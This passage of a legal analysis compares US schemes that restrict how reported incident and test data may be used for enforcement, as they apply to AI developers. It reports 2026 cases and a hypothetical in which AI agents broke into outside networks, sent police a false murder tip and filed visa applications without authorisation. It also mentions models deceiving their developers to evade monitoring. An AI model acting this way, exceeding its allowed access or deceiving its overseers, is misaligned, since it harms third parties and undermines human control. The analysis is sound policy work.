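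NASA stamps the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. It also deletes other details that could identify anyone. The FAA has promised not to seek the originals, and its circular records no breach of confidentiality since NASA took over. Because the names never reach the FAA, nobody has to search there for stray copies, as ICE had to with the Medicaid file.

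Section 91.25 of the federal aviation regulations adds a legal ban. CustomsMobile's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* reproduces the text, under which the FAA "will not use reports submitted to" NASA, or "information derived therefrom", in any enforcement action. The second phrase rules out derivative use, a point that the form in the example leaves open to argument. If the FAA punished a pilot in breach of the regulation, the pilot could raise the breach on appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), and then in federal court.

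The regulation excludes accidents and criminal offences. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the reporter's name still attached.

The ban alone would not help most pilots much. As Air Facts Journal points out, the FAA usually has other information about a violation, and it can act on that. So it also has a policy of waiving sanctions. It may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if

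- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she knew or should have known of it.

The waiver is a safe harbor, since it covers the violation however the FAA learned of it. But it exists only as policy. The circular that contains it warns readers that it lacks "the force and effect of law", and the FAA could end the waiver by issuing a new circular. To repeal section 91.25, it would have to go through rulemaking. Yet AOPA notes that pilots often file in order to get the waiver, so the part of the bargain that the FAA could most easily withdraw probably accounts for many of the system's two million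 reports. (NASA enters fewer than 20% of them in its database, according to FAA's *Business Rules*.)

In *Ferguson v. NTSB* (1982), the Ninth Circuit read the word "inadvertent" narrowly. It upheld the suspension of an airline captain who had landed at the wrong airport in Wyoming and reported it to NASA. The judges reasoned that someone who turns suddenly and spills a cup of coffee has acted inadvertently, but someone who leaves the cup on the edge of a table has made a choice, even without wanting it to fall. A developer that turned off its model's safeguards and left a route to the internet open looks more like the second person. If an AI reporting scheme copied the aviation one, the developer could lose the waiver for that reason, and it could also lose the use restriction if its report described a crime.

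### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to share technical information about cyberattacks with the government and each other, but does not require them to. It covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) gives a malicious website and a newly identified technique as examples of indicators.

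The official text in govinfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security* bars federal, state, tribal and local governments from using this information "to regulate, including an enforcement action, the lawful activities of any non-Federal entity". The ban therefore applies to state attorneys general, who are not bound by a federal agency's assurance. Agencies may still use the information when they write cybersecurity regulations.

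The act also solves some of the problems companies faced in the cases on privilege and freedom of information. Qwest waived attorney-client privilege when it gave its documents to two agencies, but a company that shares an indicator under the act does not. Agencies must withhold indicators from the public "without discretion". Nobody may sue a company for sharing an indicator in accordance with the act. This protection covers only the sharing, so the company whose network the AI agent entered could still sue over the break-in.

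The exceptions remove most of the benefit for the developer. The ban on enforcement protects "lawful activities", and breaking into another company's network is unlikely to be one. According to govinfo's text, the act also lets federal officials use indicators to investigate and prosecute certain crimes, including violations of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (section 1030 of the federal criminal code). Prosecutors may therefore use the information the developer shares to bring the charge it fears most.

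Much of the developer's file would probably fall outside the act anyway. The techniques the agent used and the addresses it connected from look like indicators, but most of the internal review and the records of the decision to reduce safeguards do not. The act also preserves the government's right to use the same information if it arrives by another lawful route.

Officials who knowingly and wilfully misuse indicators face sanctions, but the act does not expressly let a company sue the government over misuse. The company would probably have to raise the ban in its defence or in an appeal against a penalty.

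### Two lapses and a third deadline

Congress gave the act a ten-year life, and it expired on September 30, 2025, just before a government shutdown. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports that the protections lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026. Each time, Congress revived them in a spending bill. A third short extension moved the expiry date to December 11, 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

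The act's provisions "shall continue in effect" for information that companies shared before an expiry (govinfo). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) gave clients the same reading during the first lapse. An agency that received an indicator on September 30 therefore faced the same limits on using it for enforcement on October 1. The form in the example has no such clause.

The clause does not protect information that a company shares during a lapse. If a company reports an attack the day before the act expires and answers the government's follow-up questions a week later, the act protects the report but possibly not the answers. Senator Gary Peters introduced a bill during the first lapse to make the renewed protections retroactive to October 1, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers sound alarm over lapsed cybersecurity law* (2025).

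Congress may have done that in February 2026, though less explicitly. The spending law replaced the act's original end date with September 30, 2026 (Lexaris, *Effective period*), so the text now describes one unbroken period that began in December 2015. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the renewal retroactive. That is a natural reading, but the government's guidance still lists both gaps, and a company deciding whether to share information in October 2025 could not have known that Congress would later cover it.

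Congress had not voted on another extension by December 5, 2026. Negotiators were working on a funding bill that would run into late March, according to Bloomberg's *US government shutdown talks intensify*. Earlier funding bills extended the act, and this one may too. A House version of the annual defence bill would extend the act through 2035. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked any long renewal that does not also bar officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech (Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026)). Democrats take control of both chambers in January, so Paul will lose the chair.

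The lapses seem to have done less damage than companies feared. About a month into the first, an official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told reporters that sharing was "holding steady" (The Record, *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says*, 2025). The official had an interest in saying so, but Michael Daniel, who runs an alliance of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call a year later that he had not seen "too much change" either. He thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged organisations that were not yet sharing. Both accounts are impressions, and they concern companies with years of practice at sharing with the government. An AI developer deciding whether to file its first report is more like the organisations Daniel thought might have been discouraged.

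Congress did not write the act with AI in mind. Daniel believes its definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but he would add terms for threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Bureaucracy Times describes a November 2026 Government Accountability Office report in which experts raise the concern that uncertainty about liability is a key reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools. *The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can’t Afford To Botch* (2026), a policy brief from the think tank FDD, calls for similar statutory safe harbors for companies that tell the government about AI-related vulnerabilities.

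### Mandatory cyber incident reports

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require many companies to report serious cyberattacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They will have to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. Unlike the 2015 act, CIRCIA has no expiry date.

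Its ban on enforcement use is wider than the earlier one in one respect, because it protects a company's "activities" without requiring them to be lawful. Federal, state, local and tribal governments may not regulate or penalise the company that reported an incident using information about it obtained "solely through reporting directly to the Agency". Because of the word "solely", a regulator can act on the same facts if it learns them elsewhere. The ban also does not apply to a regulator that expressly lets companies satisfy its own reporting rules by filing with CISA.

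CIRCIA gives reports more protection in private lawsuits than the 2015 act does. Nobody may obtain the report, or drafts and other records that the company made solely to prepare it, through discovery or use them in evidence. A company can invoke this rule in any court or hearing, so it does not have to rely on the agency to keep a promise. The rule would ease the fear that the physicians in Wei and Heim's survey expressed. The original logs and any internal review that the company wrote for its own purposes remain open to discovery.

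Companies that fail to report have less protection. CISA can subpoena a company that it believes has not reported. If the answers suggest grounds for a prosecution or a regulatory penalty, CISA may pass them to the Attorney General or the relevant regulator, who may use them. The ban therefore gives companies a reason to report on time.

Even if a company reports on time, prosecutors may use the information to pursue crimes arising from the incident. Congress presumably had outside hackers in mind, but in the example the intruder is the developer's own agent. If CIRCIA covers the hacked company, that company will have to report the intrusion once it finds out. The ban protects the company that files the report, so the developer could not rely on it to keep the victim's report from being used against the developer. The developer might volunteer its own report, since CIRCIA also protects voluntary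 reports. But Congress wrote the scheme for companies that suffer incidents, and it is unclear how well it fits a company that caused one elsewhere.

The reporting duties are not yet in force. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for the final version. It sent that version to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and the review was still under way in November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The final terms are not public. National Law Review (2026) expects the rule to take effect in early 2027. The rule will determine who must report and how, but it cannot remove the statute's ban on enforcement use.

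In the meantime, CISA invites voluntary reports, and Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* notes that an older program for critical infrastructure information can protect these reports from disclosure. The 2002 statute behind that program also bars the government and private parties from using the information "directly" in a civil case if the company submitted it in good faith. The word "directly" seems to let them use the information as a lead.

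### Texas and Utah

Two states have written binding protection specifically for companies that test AI products. Both protect activity the state has approved in advance, but neither offers a general way to report an incident without consequences.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, created a "sandbox", a program in which companies can test AI systems for up to 36 months without some of the licences and other permissions that state law normally requires. Applicants must describe the system, assess its effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, and explain how they would deal with any harm.

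Once Texas has accepted a company into the program, the attorney general "may not file or pursue charges" for a violation of a waived law during the testing period, and state agencies may not fine the company or suspend its licence for such a violation. If an official ignores the statute, a participant can rely on it in court, which the developer cannot do with its form. The state constitution also forbids retroactive laws, which should help participants if the legislature repeals the program during a test.

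The Texas sandbox protects participants only from enforcement of laws that the state has waived. Texas cannot waive federal law, so the sandbox gives no protection against the federal hacking statute. The state also may not waive the act's central prohibitions, which include developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to incite people to harm themselves. Participants must file quarterly reports with performance figures, updates on how they are reducing risks, and user feedback. The state must keep trade secrets and other sensitive information confidential, but the act does not bar the attorney general from using a quarterly report to enforce a law that the state has not waived. Texas opened the program too recently for any participant to have completed a 36-month term.

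The same act contains a separate defence that also applies outside the sandbox. A company that discovers its own violation through testing, including red-team testing (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), can avoid liability under the act. This defence is a better model for safety test data than the sandbox because it rewards developers for finding problems, but it covers only violations of this Texas statute.

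Under a 2024 Utah law, a company can negotiate a contract, called a "regulatory mitigation agreement", with the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and any other state agency whose rules are at issue. The agreement can provide for "reduced civil fines", time to fix a violation before the state imposes a penalty, or other terms suited to the product. It also sets limits, such as how many people may use the system and what safeguards the company must maintain. The 2024 law set an initial term of 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more.

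One of Utah's first agreements was with ElizaChat, which was developing a mental health chatbot for teenagers. In January 2026 the state announced another with Doctronic, whose system renews some routine prescriptions. Both companies needed permission for services that existing rules on licensed professions made legally risky. The agreements were not designed to protect a developer reporting something that has already happened, such as a break-in.

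Participants must supply the information their agreement requires and immediately report any incident that results in harm to consumers, a privacy breach or unauthorised use of data. The office may remove a participant at any time and for any reason, and the law states that an incident report may lead to removal. A company can therefore lose its protection because it reported an incident, which discourages candour. A well-advised company would ask for a clause that keeps the agreed terms in place for anything it reported before its removal.

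### How hard each form is to withdraw

Congress could repeal the protections in the 2015 act or in CIRCIA next year. It is less certain whether reports that companies had already filed would stay protected. The Supreme Court held in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994) that courts should presume a new statute does not apply to past events unless Congress clearly says otherwise. As with a repealed regulation, the two sides would dispute whether the relevant event is the filing of the report or its later use. The clause in the 2015 act avoids most of this dispute because it expressly preserves protection for earlier information, and Congress would have to override it deliberately.

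An expiry date creates a different risk, because protection ends if legislators do nothing. Utah's lawmakers set their AI law to expire in May 2025, then moved the date to July 2027. One senator with an unrelated demand has been able to hold up a long renewal of the 2015 act, even though the renewal has support in both parties. Anyone who submits reports under such a statute should first check for a clause that keeps protecting data submitted before the law expires.

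Contracts are harder to compare with statutes. A contract binds only its parties, but a government that has signed one cannot normally change its terms alone, and Stolt-Nielsen eventually used its agreement to defeat a prosecution. Congress can still pass a law that prevents an agency from performing a contract, but the government may have to pay damages. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by agreeing to favourable accounting treatment. Congress abolished that treatment in 1989, and in *United States v. Winstar* (1996) the Supreme Court held the government liable for breach of contract. Damages would be less useful to an AI developer that reported an incident, because money would not restore the secrecy of its transcripts, and it would be odd for a court to compensate a company for a fine that it owed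 under the law.

The table ranks the forms by what the government would have to do before it could use a report it already had, not by how much they cover. The 2015 act comes second, although prosecutors could use the developer's indicators under it from the first day. The FAA's waiver is near the bottom, but it spares pilots from penalties for violations the FAA discovered itself.

| Rank | Form | What the government would have to do |
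|---|---|---|
| 1 | The enforcement agency never receives the reporter's identity (NASA's aviation system, except for crimes and accidents) | Identify the reporter from other evidence; NASA has returned the name and kept no copy |
| 2 | Statute with a clause protecting earlier data (the 2015 cyber act) | Pass a new statute that overrides the clause |
| 3 | Statute without such a clause (CIRCIA) | Pass a new statute, then persuade a court that it applies to old reports |
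| 4 | Contract that the agency has no right to end | Break the contract and defend that in court, or pass a statute and risk paying damages |
| 5 | Regulation (section 91.25) | Complete a rulemaking, defend its reasons, then persuade a court that the change applies to old reports |
| 6 | Contract that the agency may end at will (Utah) | Remove the company; the wording of the agreement decides what happens to earlier reports |
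| 7 | Published policy (the FAA's waiver, the form in the example) | Publish a new policy and, if someone can challenge it, give adequate reasons |
| 8 | An official's spoken assurance | Usually nothing |

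## What US schemes for AI incidents and safety tests promise

The example's invented form offers people who report incidents more than any US scheme for AI incidents appears to offer so far. The White House has demanded that AI companies report incidents but has promised nothing about how the government will use the reports. It has also asked agencies to limit liability for some cyberattacks, though probably not for the developers whose models carry them out. California keeps incident reports out of its public records but lets its attorney general use them. New York will start requiring reports in January 2027.

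### A duty without a statute

The Super Intelligence Force is a group of senior officials whom President Trump appointed in autumn 2026 to advise him on AI, which his administration calls "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

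On October 9, 2026, Anthropic told the force that its models had misused government websites during tests. The force's leaders responded the same day with a public statement, printed in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The leaders called reporting "not optional" and warned that they would not tolerate late notice. They also expected every AI company to "fully cooperate with federal and state law enforcement authorities", so a company that did everything the force asked would also be helping prosecutors.

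The leaders cited no law that made reporting compulsory, and Curi and colleagues point out that they did not explain what would happen to a company that did not report. They referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, presumably the accord that company chiefs had signed in late September, which Trump has called "morally binding". The force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting on October 15, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). In an interview two days later, Clayton used Anthropic's case to explain why the force was considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk, 2026), which suggests that companies did not already have a legal duty to report.

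If the developer in the example kept quiet about the break-in, it would be defying the White House but, as far as the statement shows, not breaking a reporting law. This apparent lack of a legal duty could help a developer that did report and later pleaded estoppel, since the claim is stronger when reporting is voluntary. But the statement also makes reliance harder to prove, because a company that reports after a threat may have done so because of the threat rather than an assurance.

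Michael is building the reporting system for developers, which Stan describes as a source of early warnings about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). By November 12 Michael was describing progress on national reporting standards, according to CNA. The task force has 120 days to answer the larger questions about how the government should handle AI. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) counts the 120 days from the adoption of the task force's charter on October 15, which would give it until about February 12, 2027. Developers that want a restriction on how their reports are used should ask for it now, while officials are still writing the standards. The task force can recommend a restriction, but only an agency or Congress can make it binding.

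Developers should also ask about uses other than enforcement. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the administration had deemed Anthropic a supply-chain risk for Pentagon contractors. Officials do not normally regard purchasing decisions as penalties, so an agency could keep a promise not to use reports for enforcement and still rely on them when deciding which companies may supply the government.

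### Whom the November advice would protect

The force took a softer position at a White House meeting on November 12, urging agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents. News accounts differ on whose liability it meant.

Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, reported that the task force wanted regulators to show restraint toward companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed. Geller quotes the task force on organisations that until recently had "reasonable protections in place". A Reuters report on the same statement, carried by CNA, describes options for encouraging critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. It treats Michael's reporting standards for AI developers separately.

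*IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (Marchive, 2026) gave French readers a different account, reporting that the force wanted regulators to spare AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks. *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News's summary of a Bloomberg report, also presents the advice as an incentive for AI companies to report serious incidents. Bloomberg's source, an official who asked not to be named, said the limits should last 12 months and that agencies might extend them.

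The advice probably covers companies that suffer attacks. The force's words, as Geller quotes them, are about organisations with defences to protect. The unnamed official's reasoning also fits these organisations: the standards that agencies apply after a cyber incident may be out of date, which may discourage companies from sharing information. That is a good reason to be lenient with a bank whose security was adequate last year and failed against this year's AI, but a weak reason to excuse a developer whose own agent carried out the attack. Clayton had rejected excusing such developers a month earlier, telling an interviewer, "If your product does that, you are responsible." Marchive's summary also follows Geller's opening sentence closely except on who gets relief, so Marchive may have misread it.

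An AI developer could still benefit if someone used AI to break into the developer's own systems. In the example, though, the relief would go to the company whose network the agent entered, if a regulator wanted to penalise that company for weak security.

Even that company cannot rely on the advice yet. The force asked agencies to make promises but made none itself, and no agency appears to have announced such a limit by early December. If one does, companies should check what the 12 months refer to. The agency might mean that it will never penalise an incident during that period, or only that it will not open cases until the period ends. In the second case, it would still have years to seek a penalty.

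### Who can still bring a case

The FTC enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Shorouk News reports that within days of the September accord, the FTC began preparing for legal action against AI companies over product safety. Ferguson therefore helps lead the body that demands incident reports and also heads the FTC, which could use them to sue. The FTC acts by a vote of its commissioners, so a reassurance from Ferguson would not bind it.

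The accord is voluntary, but it may also give the FTC promises to enforce. The commission has long treated a company's failure to keep its public promises, such as those in a privacy policy, as a deceptive practice. On December 3 six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If a company announces controls that stop its models from entering other people's systems, and then files a report showing that it never installed them, the FTC could use the report to argue that the announcement was deceptive. It could use the auditor's findings in the same way.

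The Justice Department keeps its power to prosecute. The June 2026 executive order told it to prioritize AI-assisted break-ins, and neither of the force's statements changed that. The department's AI Litigation Task Force, set up in January 2026, has the different job of challenging state AI laws in court. If it defeated a state's reporting law, developers might no longer have to file reports there, but the state would keep the reports it had already received.

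States can also act on their own, and the force has encouraged companies to cooperate with them. Neither the force's October demand nor its November advice limits what a state attorney general may do.

### Testing models before release

The June order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, also covers safety tests. Section 3 gives the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a process for the most capable models. The government uses classified benchmarks to decide which models qualify, then negotiates access for up to 30 days before the developer releases a model to selected partners. The National Law Review's *Technological Shifts Compel New Executive Orders for AI and Quantum Computing* calls this access a requirement in one sentence and part of a voluntary framework in the next, but notes that the order expressly does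 not create a permit system. Mondaq's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, a law-firm note, says the access is voluntary and that the order prohibits mandatory licensing of AI.

The published descriptions of the process cover access and selection but include no promise to keep test results from enforcement staff. Because the Pentagon works through the National Security Agency (NSA) and Homeland Security through CISA, several agencies could hold results from a single test. A developer that wants to limit how the results are used needs each agency to agree, for the same reason that Epstein's agreement in Florida did not protect Maxwell in New York.

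The Commerce Department's AI testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), began as the US AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. According to the department's announcement, the institute would get access to major new models before and after release and work with the companies on research into evaluating risks. The announcement did not specify what the government could do with the results if something later went wrong.

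The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes standards and does not prosecute anyone. Developers may therefore be more comfortable sending test data there than to a regulator, but they should not assume that the data will stay there. Officials recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). The Commerce Department, which includes NIST, also controls exports. In June 2026 it restricted access to some of Anthropic's models. Fortune quoted an analyst, Ben Murphy, who thought that Anthropic's openness seemed to have backfired and that developers might become less willing to discuss vulnerabilities with the government. The center's tests may have had nothing to do with the restrictions, but a promise that covers only "enforcement" does not cover decisions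 about exports or contracts.

The cooperative research agreements that NIST and other federal laboratories often sign with companies offer one model for keeping test data private. The statute behind them forbids a laboratory to disclose confidential business information it gets from its partner, and it lets agencies withhold some jointly produced results for up to five years. A testing agreement in this form would protect a developer's data from journalists and competitors more firmly than the usual exemption for business secrets, but the developer would need a further clause to keep the results out of an enforcement case.

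If the developer in the example gave the government its earlier test results before release, prosecutors would have good reason to ask for them after the break-in. Prosecutors could also demand the originals from the developer, regardless of the testing agreement's terms.

### Voluntary reports to federal agencies

Gold Eagle is a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI models discover. The Treasury, Homeland Security and the Pentagon have run it since July 2026. Companies take part voluntarily, and according to Mondaq, the clearinghouse does not change the Justice Department's criminal priorities. Information that companies share through it may qualify for the protections of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 while that act remains in force. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, another law-firm note, companies still need to consider liability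 and confidentiality before they join. FDD had Gold Eagle in mind when it called for statutory safe harbors.

The clearinghouse would suit only part of the developer's file. If the agent got into the victim's network through an unknown flaw in common software, the developer could report the flaw so that the software's maker could fix it. The report would be valuable even without the transcripts or the records of who decided to reduce the safeguards. A developer worried about prosecution could send the technical details first and get legal advice on the rest.

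On October 16, 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. The practices cover reporting, but The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes no protection for companies that follow them. The practices' definitions may still affect a later lawsuit. An "SI control incident" occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. If an attacker tricks the agent with a malicious prompt, the resulting action does not count because the agencies treat it as instructed.

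The break-in in the example looks like a control incident. That label could help the developer because the hacking statute applies to intentional access, and a company that reports a control incident is asserting that it never told the agent to enter the victim's network. But the label also implies that the developer's controls failed. The agencies advise developers to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations", which a plaintiff could quote to show that the break-in was foreseeable. The term "near-miss" creates a similar problem. It covers events that carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, so a company that uses it may be conceding that a later accident was foreseeable, which someone suing it for negligence would need to prove. A report can avoid some of these problems by describing what happened and leaving the classification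 to the agency.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers of the most computationally demanding models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers

- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines by reference to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
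- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), or tampering with or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

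If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, which may be a law enforcement agency. Nobody was hurt in the example, so the developer would have to report only if its agent had deceived it in the way the last item describes. KQED reported that the act did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, and this high threshold explains why.

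The act deals with safety tests separately. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

Incident reports and these internal risk summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists cannot use that law to get them. Developers may also remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish. But the office and the attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, so federal prosecutors could get a copy. Before sharing a report, the office and the attorney general must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and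 public safety.

Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for the larger developers. A developer can be penalised for failing to report an incident, making certain false statements, or failing to follow its own published framework, but not merely for having an incident. A truthful report could still support a penalty for failing to follow the framework. For example, if a developer promised live monitoring of dangerous tests but reported that nobody was watching, its own report would be evidence of a violation. The act has no use restriction to prevent this, and the attorney general could also use the report to enforce other state laws.

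The federal standards that Michael is writing could become enforceable through the same act. It allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept federal reporting rules, or even federal guidance, in place of the state's rules if they are at least roughly as strict. A developer that chooses to follow the federal document breaks California law if it fails to do so. It might therefore face a state penalty for not following guidance that no federal agency could enforce.

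New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and largely follows California's approach. The main difference for developers reporting a safety incident is a shorter deadline of 72 hours. The state is setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, the act has no equivalent of CIRCIA's ban on using reports for enforcement.

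The short deadline creates its own legal risk. Three days after discovering an incident, a company may not know which model was involved or how it got out, and its first explanation may be wrong. If the company later corrects that explanation, an opponent could present the correction as a change of story. The company can reduce this risk by separating confirmed facts from suspicions and dating every update.

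Illinois legislators have considered protecting developers from liability instead. SB 3444, a 2026 bill that OpenAI supported, would shield developers from liability for very large harms if they had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published their safety plans and reports. This safe harbor would depend on publishing documents in advance rather than on reporting an incident. It would not help much in the example, because the break-in falls far below the bill's thresholds, which start at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The main dispute would also be about recklessness, which the bill does not protect.

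### An exchange run by the industry

Companies can also tell each other about incidents. The AI industry has drafted terms for an exchange called SAFE, which would leave regulators' rights intact. The terms could do little to limit those rights, because a contract among companies cannot bind an agency that has not signed it. If the developer shared its transcripts through the exchange, the FTC or a grand jury could still demand them from the developer, and perhaps from other members.

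Members of such an exchange could agree not to publish each other's reports or use them in lawsuits against one another. In the example, that would be valuable if the hacked company was also a member. But each copy the exchange sends out is another that an outside plaintiff can subpoena, and the 2015 act would cover only the technical details. A clause that expressly preserves regulators' rights would also make it hard for the developer to argue that a participating agency had agreed not to use the reports for enforcement.

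### What companies reported in 2026

Several incidents from 2026 show how reporting worked without an assurance.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | Who was told, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | Summer | Days after the attack; Hugging Face had already caught it | The public, in OpenAI's first account over the summer and a full technical report on August 26 |
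| Anthropic's models enter three outside organisations | Before the end of July | In a search of past test runs | The organisations it could reach, and the public, by July 31 |
| An Anthropic model sends Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder | July 18 | September 28 | The police on October 7; the public on October 9 |
| An Anthropic model submits 20 visa applications to the State Department | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | The State Department on October 8; the Super Intelligence Force and the public on October 9 |

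The false tip has the clearest dates. Anthropic took 72 days to find it and another nine to tell the police, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police called the delay unacceptable. No public evidence shows that fear of enforcement caused the nine-day gap. Such fear also cannot explain Anthropic's silence during the first 72 days if, as it told the police, it did not yet know about the tip. A stronger legal promise might encourage companies to report incidents sooner once they find them, but companies also have to search their logs to find incidents.

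The searches have been slow across the industry. CNA reported that companies often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Victims could miss even a conspicuous intrusion. Fortune (2026) reported in July that in one of Anthropic's first three incidents, the model scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into a company's application.

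In its public account of the false tip, as in its earlier post about the intrusions, Anthropic named a precaution it had missed. It had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms.

The visa applications did little damage. A State Department official told Curi and colleagues that the department had processed none of them and that nobody had hacked its systems. But on the day Anthropic reported the incidents to the Super Intelligence Force, the force described them as "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems. Its statement named no penalty, but the word "fraudulent" has legal consequences, and the force used it before any court or agency had examined what Anthropic intended. A general counsel deciding whether to report a similar incident would notice that, and would also have to consider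 how the White House might have reacted if it had discovered the applications itself.

An agency's assurance would not bind private groups or members of Congress, and both have put pressure on AI companies. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Members of Congress also wrote to Anthropic. In a follow-up letter, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, they complained that the company had not answered an earlier question about whether anyone had seen unusual network traffic before July 23. They also asked whether anyone had collected the network logs and who was responsible for reviewing them. An enforcement lawyer would want those logs, and the members asked about them without a subpoena.

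### The schemes compared

The last column lists the doctrine that would give a reporter its best argument if the government used its submitted data for enforcement.

| Scheme | Promise about enforcement use | Legal form | Who is bound | How it can be withdrawn | Doctrine that could help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force's demand for reports (October 2026) | None; it expects cooperation with law enforcement | Public statement that refers to a voluntary accord | Nobody, on the statement alone | A new statement | Due process, if an official separately made a specific promise to get the report |
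| The force's advice on liability (November 2026) | Agencies should limit liability for 12 months, probably for companies that suffer attacks | Advice to agencies | Nobody until an agency adopts it | A new statement; agencies may also ignore it | None yet; if an agency adopts it, the duty to explain a change of policy |
| Early access under the June 2026 order | None published | Executive order and voluntary arrangements | The agencies that agree to terms, as far as those terms go | A new order, or whatever the terms allow | Contract, if the terms restrict use |
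| Commerce Department testing agreements | None in the 2024 announcement | Agreements with individual developers | The parties | Whatever the agreement allows | Contract, if the agreement restricts use |
| Gold Eagle | None of its own; the 2015 act restricts regulatory use of qualifying information | Voluntary program, with a statute behind some of the sharing | Federal, state, tribal and local governments, for qualifying information | The administration can close the program; the statute can expire or Congress can repeal it | The statute's use restriction, which has an exception for hacking crimes |
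| NIST, NSA and CISA incident practices | None described | Voluntary guidance | Nobody | New guidance | None from the guidance itself |
| California's SB 53 | None; reports are exempt from public records requests | Statute | State bodies, on public disclosure | A new statute | The exemption, against public release only |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | None | Statute | Developers, which must report | A new statute | None specific to enforcement; due process if an official made a separate promise |
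| SAFE (draft) | None; regulators keep their rights | Proposed terms for an industry exchange | Members, if they sign | Whatever the final terms allow | Contract, against other members only |

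## EU and UK law on promises, and its application to AI reports

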